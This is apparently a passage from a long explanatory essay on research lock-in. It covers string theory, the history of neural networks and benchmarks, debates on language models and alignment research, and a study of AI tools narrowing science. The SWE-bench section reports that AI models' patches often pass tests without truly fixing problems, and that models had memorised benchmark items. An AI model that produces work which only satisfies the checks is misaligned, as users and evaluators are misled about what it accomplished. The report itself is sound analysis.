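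How much the LHC's null results should lower a physicist's belief in supersymmetry depends on how likely they thought the collider was to find it if it were true. Suppose two physicists both gave supersymmetry a 50% chance of being true, but one thought the LHC would then have an 80% chance of finding it and the other thought 30%. After the null results, the first should give it a 17% chance of being true and the second 41%. In *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, Dawid and Wells (2024) analysed the question in much more detail and found that optimists should lower their belief moderately and still find the theory quite plausible, while very pessimistic physicists should hardly change their minds. Even the experiments that physicists can do therefore leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

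### The case that string theory crowded out its rivals

The argument over quantum gravity is harder to settle. *String theory* replaces point-like particles with tiny vibrating strings. One of their vibrations behaves like the particle that would carry gravity. The theory needs extra dimensions and, in its main versions, supersymmetry. Its best-known rival, *loop quantum gravity*, applies quantum theory to space itself, so that areas and volumes come in indivisible units. It doesn't try to unify the forces.

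Lee Smolin, who helped develop loop quantum gravity and has worked on string theory, argued in his 2006 book *The Trouble with Physics* that string theory had gained far more support than its results justified. He had made much of this case a year earlier in *Why No 'New Einstein'?* (Smolin, 2005). In his account, young theorists who join a large programme get recommendations from powerful senior people and can publish quickly with established techniques. Those who develop their own ideas have to invent the techniques too, so they publish less and receive fewer citations. Meanwhile, string theory had lost its early promise of a single theory with testable predictions, because researchers had found evidence for more than 10³⁰⁰ versions of it.

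This is close to Mabrok's institutional lock-in, and Smolin gives an example of the harm it can do. For decades, research on the foundations of quantum mechanics got almost no support in the United States because physicists thought it was unproductive. Then quantum information became a fast-moving field and produced important results about those foundations. Smolin argues that physicists could have found these results all along.

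Hossenfelder's *Lost in Math* (2018) focuses on the proxies physicists use for truth. She argues that physicists learn to find certain kinds of theory beautiful, treat that feeling as evidence, and invent new theories of the same kind when the old ones fail. She attributes the failed predictions of supersymmetric particles to this habit.

The best data on jobs come from a website where physicists report permanent appointments in particle theory. The physicist Erich Poppitz compiled the entries, and a Physics Forums thread, *Sociology of Physics*, gives averages of his counts for the United States and Canada.

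| Years | Theorists hired per year | String theorists among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2001 | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| 2002–2004 | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| 2005–2007 | 23 | 6 | 26% |
| 2008–2010 | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| 2011–2013 | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| 2014 | 9 | 1 | 11% |

String theory's share of new jobs was already falling when Smolin's book appeared, so universities could turn away from it without experimental evidence against it. But the jobs don't seem to have gone to researchers working on other theories of quantum gravity. Peter Woit, another critic of string theory, wrote in *Latest from the Rumor Mill* that most offers were going to cosmologists and to theorists who build models for experiments to test, and that departments still hired only in a few fashionable areas. The table doesn't show how loop researchers fared, since many of them work in groups that specialise in gravity rather than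 particle physics.

Poppitz also had to decide who counted as a string theorist. *Which String Theorists Are You Complaining About?* (2024), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, points out that most talks at the field's main annual conference don't use anything specific to strings. Many people who made their names in string theory now study other subjects, and their interests and former students are still influential. The post calls the result "string friendliness" and accepts that supporters of rival theories must find it isolating.

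In 1998 Carlo Rovelli, one of the founders of loop quantum gravity, made what he called an amateurish count of papers for *Strings, loops and others*. He found 69 a month on string theory and 25 on loop quantum gravity. String theory accounted for about half of all papers on quantum gravity, according to the fuller breakdown in APS's *Matters of Gravity*. The two communities also rarely met. A few years later, Smolin noted in *How far are we from the quantum theory of gravity?* that the annual string conference had never included a talk on loop quantum gravity.

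### The case for trusting string theory

In *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), the philosopher and former physicist Richard Dawid gave three arguments to defend string theorists' confidence in their theory. Daniele Oriti summarizes them in *No alternative to proliferation* (2017).

The *no-alternatives argument* is that a theory is more likely to be true if people have looked for other theories that do the same job and found none. String theorists say nobody has found another consistent theory of all the forces, including gravity.

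The argument from *unexpected explanatory coherence* applies when a theory explains something it wasn't designed to explain. In the 1970s, physicists derived a formula for the entropy of a black hole, which should reflect the number of ways its microscopic parts can be arranged. In 1996, Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used string theory to count those arrangements for certain idealised black holes, and got exactly the value the formula predicts. Loop quantum gravity also gives an entropy proportional to a black hole's surface area, but its researchers traditionally had to adjust a free parameter to match the formula.

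The *meta-inductive argument* relies on the record of earlier theories that physicists trusted for similar reasons. A good example is the Higgs boson, which theorists proposed in 1964 and experimenters found 48 years later. Yet in the 2011 survey, only 41% of theorists gave the LHC at least a 60% chance of finding the Standard Model Higgs boson. The record must also include supersymmetry at LHC energies, which many theorists found convincing for similar reasons but which hasn't appeared.

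Dawid accepts that none of the arguments is enough alone. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) cites his view that significant support requires at least two of them together.

String theory has also produced results that don't depend on whether it describes nature. In 1991 physicists used it to predict how many curves of each type lie on a certain six-dimensional shape. For one type they got 317,206,375. Two mathematicians had calculated a different number, but they found an error in their computer program, and their corrected result matched the physicists'. A relation discovered in 1997 connects some theories of gravity to theories of strongly interacting particles without gravity. Physicists used it to calculate that certain very hot fluids should have extremely low viscosity, and collider experiments later found that a hot fluid of quarks and gluons has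 a viscosity close to the calculated value. The calculation was for a simplified relative of the real fluid, so the agreement shows that the mathematics is useful but not that particles are strings.

Hossenfelder accepts that work of this kind is fruitful. 4gravitons' *Most of String Theory Is Not String Pheno* (2016) replies that most string theorists do such work, and that far fewer make bold claims about the real world. If so, the field explored more than its critics suggest, although this doesn't answer Smolin's complaint that other theories of quantum gravity lacked support.

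The rivals have serious problems too. Rovelli wrote in 1998 that loop quantum gravity was hard to connect with physics at ordinary energies. Researchers still haven't shown convincingly that it reproduces Einstein's theory, which works extremely well at those energies. 4gravitons writes that the most common objections to the rivals are usually wrong, but are often simplified versions of correct objections that the rivals' supporters can't answer well.

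In *Considerations on Quantum Gravity Phenomenology* (2021), Rovelli calls the absence of supersymmetric particles at the LHC "a victory" for programmes that never expected them. He is right that if finding them would have supported string theory, not finding them must count against it. But string theory allows supersymmetric partners to be far too heavy for the LHC to produce, so the null results count much more against natural supersymmetry than against string theory. They also don't confirm any particular prediction of loop quantum gravity.

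### When is the lack of an alternative evidence?

The strength of the no-alternatives argument depends on how thoroughly people have looked for alternatives. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a good rival to string theory exists, and that if one does, each serious independent attempt to find it has a 3% chance of success. Five failed attempts would raise the probability that no rival exists from 50% to only 54%, while 100 would raise it to 95%.

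The strength of the argument depends on how many independent attempts people have made to find a rival. If 100 theorists learn the same methods and look in the same places, we may learn little more from their failure than from one theorist's. There could also be rivals that nobody has thought to look for, as Stanford's history of unconceived alternatives suggests. And if Smolin is right about hiring, the lack of strong rivals is partly a result of string theory's dominance, so it can't also justify that dominance. But people have looked for rivals: loop quantum gravity researchers and others have published steadily for decades. The argument gives string theory some support, but nobody can say how much without knowing how likely the search was to succeed.

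A mathematical proof could avoid this problem, because it covers theories that nobody has thought of. Several groups have tried to derive string theory's *scattering amplitudes*, the formulas that give the probability of each outcome when particles collide, from general assumptions. *A Bootstrap Principle for the Spectrum and Scattering of Strings* (2024) derived the amplitude for open strings, which have loose ends, from two assumptions. One is that collisions with large deflections become rare very quickly as energy increases, and the other is that certain contributions cancel at an infinite series of values.

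Gravity comes from closed strings, which form loops. *Uniqueness Criteria for the Virasoro-Shapiro Amplitude* (Remmen, 2024) acknowledges that physicists knew much less about whether the formula for closed strings was unique than they did for open strings. A year later, *Strings from Almost Nothing* (2025) derived both formulas and argued that string theory "emerges inevitably from a few simple assumptions". It also notes that an earlier uniqueness argument used an assumption that was once thought to hold universally but often fails. *Infrared Consistency and the Uniqueness of String Amplitudes* (2026) starts from the low-energy form of supergravity, a hypothetical supersymmetric extension of Einstein's theory. It finds strong evidence for the string formula, but part of the derivation relies on a conjecture.

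These results strengthen the defence more than another failed search would. However, they cover only the simplest approximation to a few types of collision, and they assume that scattering at high energies is very soft, which is a characteristic feature of string theory. A supporter of loop quantum gravity can accept the mathematics but doubt that scattering in nature is that soft.

### What physicists think now

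*Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 1,675 people to a 2025 online questionnaire from the American Physical Society's *Physics Magazine*. Asked for the best candidate for a theory of quantum gravity, 18.9% chose string theory and 12.7% chose loop quantum gravity. Another 17.7% thought gravity isn't quantum, and 28.7% had no opinion. On the constants of nature, 15.7% thought a principle such as naturalness fixes them, while 26.0% thought their values need no further explanation.

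Anyone could answer, so the percentages may not represent physicists in general. But *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025) found similar support for string theory in a smaller group of 85 scientists at a 2024 conference on black holes. Of these, 21% chose string theory and 51% chose "other" or had no opinion. String theory was the most popular named theory in both surveys, but about four in five respondents didn't choose it.

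### Telling a trap from the right hill

String theorists would have much the same experience whether string theory is the right approach or the field is trapped at a local optimum. In either case, able people would join the field, its mathematics would keep producing surprises, and its rivals would progress slowly. Colliders would find no evidence for string theory even if it is right, because the relevant energies are out of reach. If the field is trapped, people would join because that is where the jobs and techniques are, the surprises would come from having a large group of good mathematicians, and rivals would progress slowly because they have few researchers.

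In the earlier cases, tests that didn't depend on the community's own judgement separated these possibilities. Aircraft flew, ulcer patients stayed well, and genetic studies with hundreds of thousands of people failed to find the old effects. Without such tests, fashion and the number of supporters matter more. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, if evidence can't distinguish the two paradigms at all and evaluators have even a slight bias, whichever paradigm starts with the majority wins. String theory's falling share of jobs shows that real departments don't behave so simply, but a change of fashion doesn't show which theory is better.

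Slow progress doesn't prove that the field chose the wrong approach. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) describes the search for physics beyond the Standard Model as stagnant rather than degenerating, and attributes much of the stagnation to the Standard Model's success, which leaves theorists few failed predictions to learn from. In *Lost in Math?* (2019), his review of Hossenfelder's book, Jeremy Butterfield agrees that fundamental physics should be more diverse, but not that beauty has misled it, because experts with the same knowledge can reasonably disagree about which programmes are promising.

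Experiments may settle part of the dispute. In 2017 two groups proposed testing whether gravity can entangle two small objects. If it can, that would be strong evidence that gravity is quantum. Such a result could change the minds of the 17.7% who think it isn't, but it wouldn't decide between string theory and loop quantum gravity, since both treat gravity as quantum.

Exploration costs much less in theory than in experiment, because theorists mainly need salaries and time. Smolin proposed a small number of ten-year fellowships for people under 40 who work on their own ideas. Supporters of string theory also have a reason to want these fellowships, because the no-alternatives argument would be much stronger if well-funded rival theories still failed after a serious attempt.

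## Machine learning: an abandoned approach that returned, and the benchmarks that steer it

Physicists who work on quantum gravity have almost no experiments to help them choose between their theories. Machine-learning researchers can test a new method on a standard set of problems within days, yet for decades most of them neglected the *neural network*, the approach that later took over their field. A neural network is a program built from many simple units. It learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between those units.

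### What *Perceptrons* proved

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced an early neural network, the perceptron, in 1958. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. After a mistake, it adjusts the weights. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes the publicity that followed, including an article in *Science* headed "Human Brains Replaced?". Marvin Minsky resented the attention. He was a leader of the rival *symbolic* approach, in which programmers write down facts and rules for a machine to reason with. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such machines can't do.

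A simple example is "one or the other, but not both". The perceptron should answer yes to the inputs (1,0) and (0,1), and no to (0,0) and (1,1). With weights w₁ and w₂, this requires

w₁ > θ, w₂ > θ, 0 ≤ θ and w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

The first two conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is more than 2θ, which is at least θ because θ isn't negative. That contradicts the last condition, so no weights work. Minsky and Papert proved more general theorems, for instance that a perceptron can't determine whether a picture contains an odd number of dots unless at least one of its units receives input from the whole picture.

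An extra layer of units solves the simple example. One unit turns on when at least one input is on, another turns on when both are, and a final unit turns on only when the first is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers could do more, but nobody had a good way to train them. They wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and said that confirming or rejecting this judgment was an important research problem. Many readers treated it as proven, like the theorems, but it turned out to be wrong.

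The symbolic researchers also had much more money. Koch and Peterson report that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963, much of it for Minsky. It then gave leading groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon two to three million dollars a year, with few conditions. Papert later told the story as a fable in his essay *One AI or Many?*, reproduced on The Daily Papert. A jealous "artificial sister" wants Lord DARPA's money for herself, and Minsky and Papert are the huntsmen who set out to kill her "natural sister", the study of neural nets. Papert also admitted there that "some hostility" lay behind the book.

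A few people continued working on neural networks with support from elsewhere. Kunihiko Fukushima developed layered networks for recognising shapes at the laboratories of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised *backpropagation*, which calculates how much each connection contributes to an error, so that gradient descent can train several layers at once. At AT&T's Bell Labs, Yann LeCun built networks that read handwritten digits, and banks used them to process cheques.

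By the early 2000s neural networks were out of favour again. Training them was slow, took a lot of trial and error, and was not guaranteed to find the best weights. Support vector machines, a popular rival, offered that guarantee. Researchers avoided neural networks partly because they feared that training would stop at a poor local optimum. Later work on saddle points by Dauphin and colleagues suggested that this danger had been exaggerated. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a small programme under Hinton, which brought together LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others who still believed in the approach.

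### The ImageNet result

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its annual competition, programs learned from about 1.2 million of them and then made five guesses at the main object in each new photograph. It counted as an error if all five were wrong. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, and won with an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, which used conventional methods, had 26.2%. The 2011 winner had also had about 26%, so conventional methods had almost stopped improving.

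AlexNet contained little new theory. Koch and Peterson describe its design as nearly identical to a network LeCun had built in 1989, but with 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000. Other researchers changed direction so quickly that *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats 2013 as the first year of the new paradigm, *deep learning*, which uses neural networks with many layers. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma" around deep learning. He thinks the community might still not have accepted it without benchmarks such as ImageNet.

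### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) blames much of the delay on the available machines. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits existing hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

Training a neural network consists mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which can be split into many small calculations done at the same time. An ordinary processor is badly suited to this because it does most of its work in sequence and fetches data from memory through a single channel. Graphics processors, developed for video games and films, do many simple calculations at once, and researchers started using them for neural networks in the 2000s. Hooker cites a 2012 Google project that needed 16,000 ordinary processor cores to learn to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores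 and four graphics processors. Software had also favoured the symbolic approach, since the main AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, were designed for logic.

This suggests that Minsky and Papert's book did less harm than people usually say. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, whereas the original had taken three days. With generous funding in the 1970s, researchers might have found good training methods sooner, but they would still have had to wait for machines that could train anything like AlexNet.

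It is harder to show that a hardware lottery is holding back better ideas today. Hooker's example is capsule networks, a design meant to recognise objects from different angles, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics processors. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so nobody will build one for an idea with few users. But Hooker accepts that we can rarely know whether an idea would have succeeded on other hardware, and capsule networks may not have been good enough anyway.

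*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the worry to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Chips built for Transformers could shut out alternatives such as text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it. So far this hasn't happened. In 2025, companies released text-diffusion models that run very fast on ordinary graphics processors.

### How benchmarks admit new methods and then favour old ones

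A *benchmark* measures progress with a number. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists its four parts: a problem, a standard dataset with some examples held back for testing, a score, and a public ranking. For example, the target might be a program that understands speech, and the proxy might be the share of words it transcribes correctly from a particular set of recordings.

DARPA introduced the benchmark system in the 1980s because it had funded AI research for years and couldn't tell what the research had achieved. Koch and Peterson describe the first competition, in 1987, between a rule-based speech recogniser from Carnegie Mellon and a statistical one from the company BBN. Linguists had dismissed the statistical method as "dumb engineering", but it won narrowly, and the following year it won easily against more competitors.

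Neural networks benefited in the same way in 2012. Hinton's team didn't have to persuade reviewers who disliked their approach, because anyone could compare error rates of 15.3% and 26.2%. In Akerlof and Michaillat's terms, a good benchmark increases a field's power, so evaluators' loyalty to a paradigm matters less.

But a benchmark helps a new method only once that method beats the best existing one. Neural networks wouldn't have done that in 2005, and Hinton's group survived until 2012 on money from funders who didn't require it to beat the best methods. Suppose an established method scores 90%, and a new one scores 80% but could reach 95% after ten years of work. A student who raises the established method to 90.5% can publish a record, but a student who raises the new one to 83% still has a method that ranks below the established one.

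Koch and Peterson argue that this is how machine learning became a *monoculture*. They interviewed 45 people and analysed 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018. After 2013, work on neural networks grew rapidly, while work on the other main methods stayed about level, so its share of the field shrank. Researchers had once also valued methods that needed little data or that people could understand, but tables of accuracy scores largely replaced the graphs that showed how much data a method needed. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that the rise of deep learning and the focus on accuracy reinforced each other, because deep learning did best on accuracy and was so hard to understand that reviewers had little else to judge it by.

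The publication counts would look much the same if researchers had dropped the other methods because those methods were worse. Koch and Peterson don't claim that the monoculture was a mistake. They think the question of whether monocultures produce knowledge better or worse than freer research can't be answered, and they point out that AI made its most dramatic progress under this system.

Many researchers also test their methods on the same few datasets. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues examined 26,691 papers on 133 types of task. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. By 2020 the median was 0.60, the value ten datasets would give if two accounted for 74% of uses and the other eight shared the rest equally. Allowing for the size and age of each field, the coefficient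 had risen by 0.113 since 2015. In an interview for AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch says that about 12 institutions created the datasets behind at least half of all usage. He stresses that the study measured the risk of distorted progress and didn't look for the distortion.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by the original procedure and tested existing programs on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the programs that had done best on the old test generally did best on the new one too. This resembles the benign case of Goodhart's law described earlier, since after years of competition the scores were too high but still ranked the programs usefully. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine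 learning", because statisticians would have predicted that reusing public test data so often would ruin the data's value as a test.

Researchers have complained about benchmarks for almost as long as they have used them. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) quotes the editor of a leading journal objecting in 1992 that researchers measured accuracy on standard datasets "without regard to performance on a larger external task". *Position* (2026) makes a similar case and notes that random variation between training runs can be larger than the improvement a paper reports. The field advanced enormously between 1992 and 2026, so a proxy with these faults can evidently be useful for a long time.

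### SWE-bench Verified, a worn-out measure

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. An AI model receives the code and a description of the problem and writes a *patch*, a change meant to fix it. The patch succeeds if the changed code passes a set of automatic tests. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, and AI companies soon reported scores on it with nearly every new model.

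The tests are a proxy for code that people would want to use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for the reviewers' strictness, because they accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had adopted. Some of the rejected patches were merely untidy, while others failed to fix the problem or broke something else. However, the models had one attempt and no feedback, unlike most human programmers, and the newest dated from 2025.

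OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported two more faults. Engineers checked 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed and found that 59.4% had serious flaws, such as tests that required a function name the description never mentioned. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so it would be very hard for a model to score much above 84% honestly. OpenAI also tested a leading model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some of the problems or their official solutions, which they had evidently seen in training.

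These faults push scores in opposite directions, so they are hard to correct for. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it is unclear how much of that gain came from better programming. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and recommended a newer benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, as it stood in September 2026, labels the benchmark "Flawed", although the organisation had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems contained errors. OpenAI's switch after about 18 months is an example of the policy that Neth favours.

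### Are language models themselves a dead end?

A large language model begins as a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. Some well-known researchers think these models are a local optimum, successful enough to attract most of the money but unable to lead to human-level intelligence. In February 2023, LeCun called them an "off-ramp" on the highway towards it. Several critics have made testable predictions.

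| Critic and date | Prediction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | No model trained on text, however powerful, will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong; chatbots could answer such questions about a year later |
| Gary Marcus, May 2022 | In 2029, AI still won't be able to turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Close to refuted; AI has done this for very long and difficult proofs |
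| François Chollet, published 2024 | Training runs costing billions of dollars may improve models by only about 20% | Hard to test, because companies changed their training methods as well as spending more |
| Yann LeCun, January 2025 | Within five years, nobody sensible will use language models as the central part of an AI system | Not due until 2030, but they are still central to the leading systems |

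LeCun also argued mathematically that if a model makes a fatal error with probability *e* at each word, it gets through *n* words without one with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At one such error per 1,000 words, that probability is 37% for an answer of 1,000 words and less than 0.01% for one of 10,000. But the formula assumes that a model can't correct its mistakes. A low success rate also matters less when answers can be checked. If a checker reliably rejects wrong answers, a model that succeeds 37% of the time will produce at least one right answer in ten independent attempts about 99% of the time. The AI proof on the Navier-Stokes problem, which the proof checker Lean verified, shows that systems of this kind can carry out very long chains of reasoning.

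Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022) that neural networks are unreliable on their own and that researchers should combine them with explicit rules and symbols. He was wrong if he meant that progress was about to stop. But some of the most impressive results since then have come from the kind of combination he recommended, in which neural networks write proofs and Lean, a symbolic program, checks them.

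Chollet's case is more directly about lock-in. In 2019 he published ARC, a set of visual puzzles that tests whether a program can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Language models did badly on it for years. In June 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards general intelligence by five to ten years, partly because language models had drawn attention away from everything else. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, compared with about 5% for the earlier GPT-4o, and Chollet accepted this as a breakthrough. He had told Koch and Peterson that researchers would explore new directions only once the current approach had "run out of steam".

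Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, called language models a dead end in September 2025. He objects that they imitate what people have written instead of pursuing goals and learning from the consequences. This description is partly out of date, since companies now also train the models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. But the models still start from human text, and they need far more of it than a person does. Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, whereas a child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13.

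The strongest version of the claim is now that a different kind of system, which learned continuously from a modest amount of experience, would eventually be much better than language models, but that researchers are unlikely to develop it. Early versions would score worse than language models on every benchmark and might run badly on chips designed for Transformers, and their developers would have to compete for staff with very rich companies. This claim no longer depends on anything that language models can't do. They could go on proving theorems and still be a local optimum, like 000 in the three-choice field.

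This version has the same weakness as Mabrok's argument, because nobody has shown that the better system exists. The alternatives do have some funding. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds models of the physical world. Researchers have also kept changing language models by adding trial-and-error training, tools and teams of agents, and each addition improved them. One would expect this at a saddle point rather than a local optimum.

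### The same charge against alignment research

In 2017 two prize-winning researchers complained that deep learning had become "alchemy", because nobody understood why it worked. LeCun replied that preferring methods with a good theory to methods that work better is like looking for your car keys under a street light when you know you lost them elsewhere. In December 2024 the *AI alignment* researcher John Wentworth used the same comparison against experimenters. Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems, including ones far more capable than people, do what their designers intend. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth argues that most of the field works on problems where progress is easy to show and neglects the ones on which humanity's survival depends.

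Wentworth explains this by selection. In his example, Alice spends months on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows when its sensors may be giving false readings, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other, produces some small results, and keeps his funding. Over time the field fills up with people like Bob, much as careless laboratories multiply in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation. Wentworth adds that newcomers who notice a hard problem tend to back away from it and return to an easier one. He recommends recruiting people with about the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist and keeping them largely separate from the existing field.

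The selection story doesn't show that Bob's work is useless. Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems could also be the right ones, and he says he is assuming the field's failure rather than arguing for it.

Several commenters disputed that starting point. One held almost the opposite view, that theoretical alignment work was ungrounded speculation and that the field's worst mistake was waiting so long to experiment on real models. Another pointed out that theorists disagree about which problems are hard, so someone who refuses to be distracted may spend years on the wrong one. A third thought Wentworth was far too confident that Alice's problem was beyond her, since no proof rules out a solution and people often give up at the first obstacle. Wentworth had blamed recruitment through university student clubs, but a commenter familiar with MATS, a large training programme for alignment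 researchers, said that only about 20% of its recent participants were undergraduates.

The most interesting reply drew on the history of deep learning. For years, experts on language and vision insisted that neural networks were only imitating the surface of intelligence, and many academics took little notice of early language models that now look like important steps. Work that seems shallow may therefore turn out to be important, and the commenter suggested that *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a neural network, might be an example. Wentworth largely agreed about interpretability, and thought it might be on track to solve the central problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seemed to have.

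Opinions were still divided when readers of the forum LessWrong later reviewed the post. One gave it +4 points for its account of flinching and recruitment, and another gave it −4 because they found it unhelpful on balance.

Alignment researchers have no equivalent of the ImageNet competition to settle which approach works. Such a benchmark would have to show how AI systems more capable than their overseers will behave when people can no longer correct them, but so far researchers can test only weaker systems or artificial situations. Until they have a better test, a theorist with the right idea can't prove it the way Hinton's team did, and experimenters can't show that their good results will still hold once people can't correct the systems.

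## AI tools in research: more papers, fewer topics

The tools that machine-learning researchers build now affect how people in other fields do research. An AI system could help a stuck field by trying approaches that nobody there has time for, but it could also narrow the range of topics people study by giving thousands of researchers the same advice.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compared research that uses AI with research that doesn't. It found that scientists who use AI publish far more and receive far more citations, but AI-assisted papers cover a narrower range of topics.

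### What 41 million papers show

The study covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It leaves out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods as well as use them. Hao and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. It identified 310,957, or 0.75% of the total.

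Twelve experts then checked a sample of 1,320 papers without seeing the model's answers. Measured against their labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1. This score combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of AI papers that the model found. The model can't detect uses that the title and abstract don't mention, such as help with writing. Most of the AI papers date from before chatbots and used techniques such as image classifiers. Results were similar for papers published since 2023, but there are fewer of them and they have had little time to attract citations.

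To measure the breadth of topics, Hao and colleagues used another model to turn each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on related subjects get similar lists. In each discipline they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others at random. For each set they calculated the average position *c* and the distance from it to the farthest paper:

KE = max ‖*p*ᵢ − *c*‖,

where *p*ᵢ is the position of paper *i*. They called this distance the *knowledge extent* and repeated the calculation 1,000 times.

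Engagement here means how often papers that cite the same original work also cite each other. Ten such papers form 45 pairs, so if nine of those pairs are linked by a citation, engagement is 20%.

| Measure | AI users or AI papers, compared with others |
|---|---|
| Papers per researcher per year | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations per researcher per year | 4.84 times as many |
| Time until a junior scientist first leads a project | 7.33 years instead of 8.70 |
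| Junior scientists per team | 1.99 instead of 2.89 |
| Knowledge extent | 4.63% smaller |
| Engagement among papers that cite the same work | 22% lower |

The advantages for individual scientists are probably much smaller than the first two rows suggest. Hao and colleagues count scientists as AI users if they have published at least one paper that used AI, and people who publish more have more chances to do so. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI, a scientist with 100 papers would have a 53% chance of counting as a user, and one with ten papers only 7%. AI users would then be more productive on average even if AI didn't help them.

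In the supplement, Hao and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They matched scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with others who had done equally well until then but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users received 24% more citations a year and published 10% more papers. Even these figures may be too high, because scientists who go on to publish a lot are more likely to try AI eventually, which excludes them from the group that never used it.

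Newer tools may have larger effects on output. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 2.1 million preprints, which found that researchers who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. The analysis also found an influx of manuscripts with more complex language and weaker content. Novelty and major breakthroughs haven't increased to match. Committees that count papers are therefore relying on a proxy that AI makes easy to raise.

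### Does AI cause the narrowing?

The abstract of the *Nature* paper states that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". The figure compares the spread of topics in two samples of the same size, one of AI papers and one of other papers. It doesn't compare science before and after AI, or mean that researchers have abandoned 4.63% of topics. Adding AI papers to the literature can't reduce the range of topics it covers, so science as a whole becomes narrower only if AI work replaces work that would have been more varied.

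The AI papers may be closer together partly because researchers adopted AI where data were already plentiful. To test this, Hao and colleagues counted words such as "data" and "dataset" in the papers on each topic. The correlation between these counts and the share of AI papers was 0.24 in the early machine-learning era, 0.36 in the deep-learning era and 0.43 since 2023. AI use was almost unrelated to a topic's funding or earlier citations.

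But plentiful data can't easily explain the whole difference. When Hao and colleagues divided topics into ten groups by how often their papers mentioned data, AI papers were still less spread out within each group. AI papers may also resemble each other because they share methods. Two abstracts about neural networks have words in common even if one concerns tumours and the other earthquakes. Comparing AI papers with papers that share some other method, such as a type of microscopy, would help show how much this matters.

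The drop in engagement also has more than one explanation. Hao and colleagues use the term "lonely crowds" for researchers who gather around popular AI papers without noticing each other. But they also found that the papers citing an AI paper were 3.46% more spread out than those citing other work. If a biologist and a geologist both cite the same image classifier, they have little reason to cite each other.

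Hao and colleagues report that the closest pairs of papers that didn't cite each other were much closer than the closest pairs that did, which they present as evidence of duplicated work. But their sample contained about ten times as many pairs that didn't cite each other, so we should expect some of those to be closer by chance.

Hao and colleagues accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect. To do that, researchers would need to track the topics scientists choose before and after gaining access to AI, ideally with access assigned at random. The present evidence fits the moderate claim that AI use is concentrated where data are plentiful and that scientists have career reasons to move into those areas.

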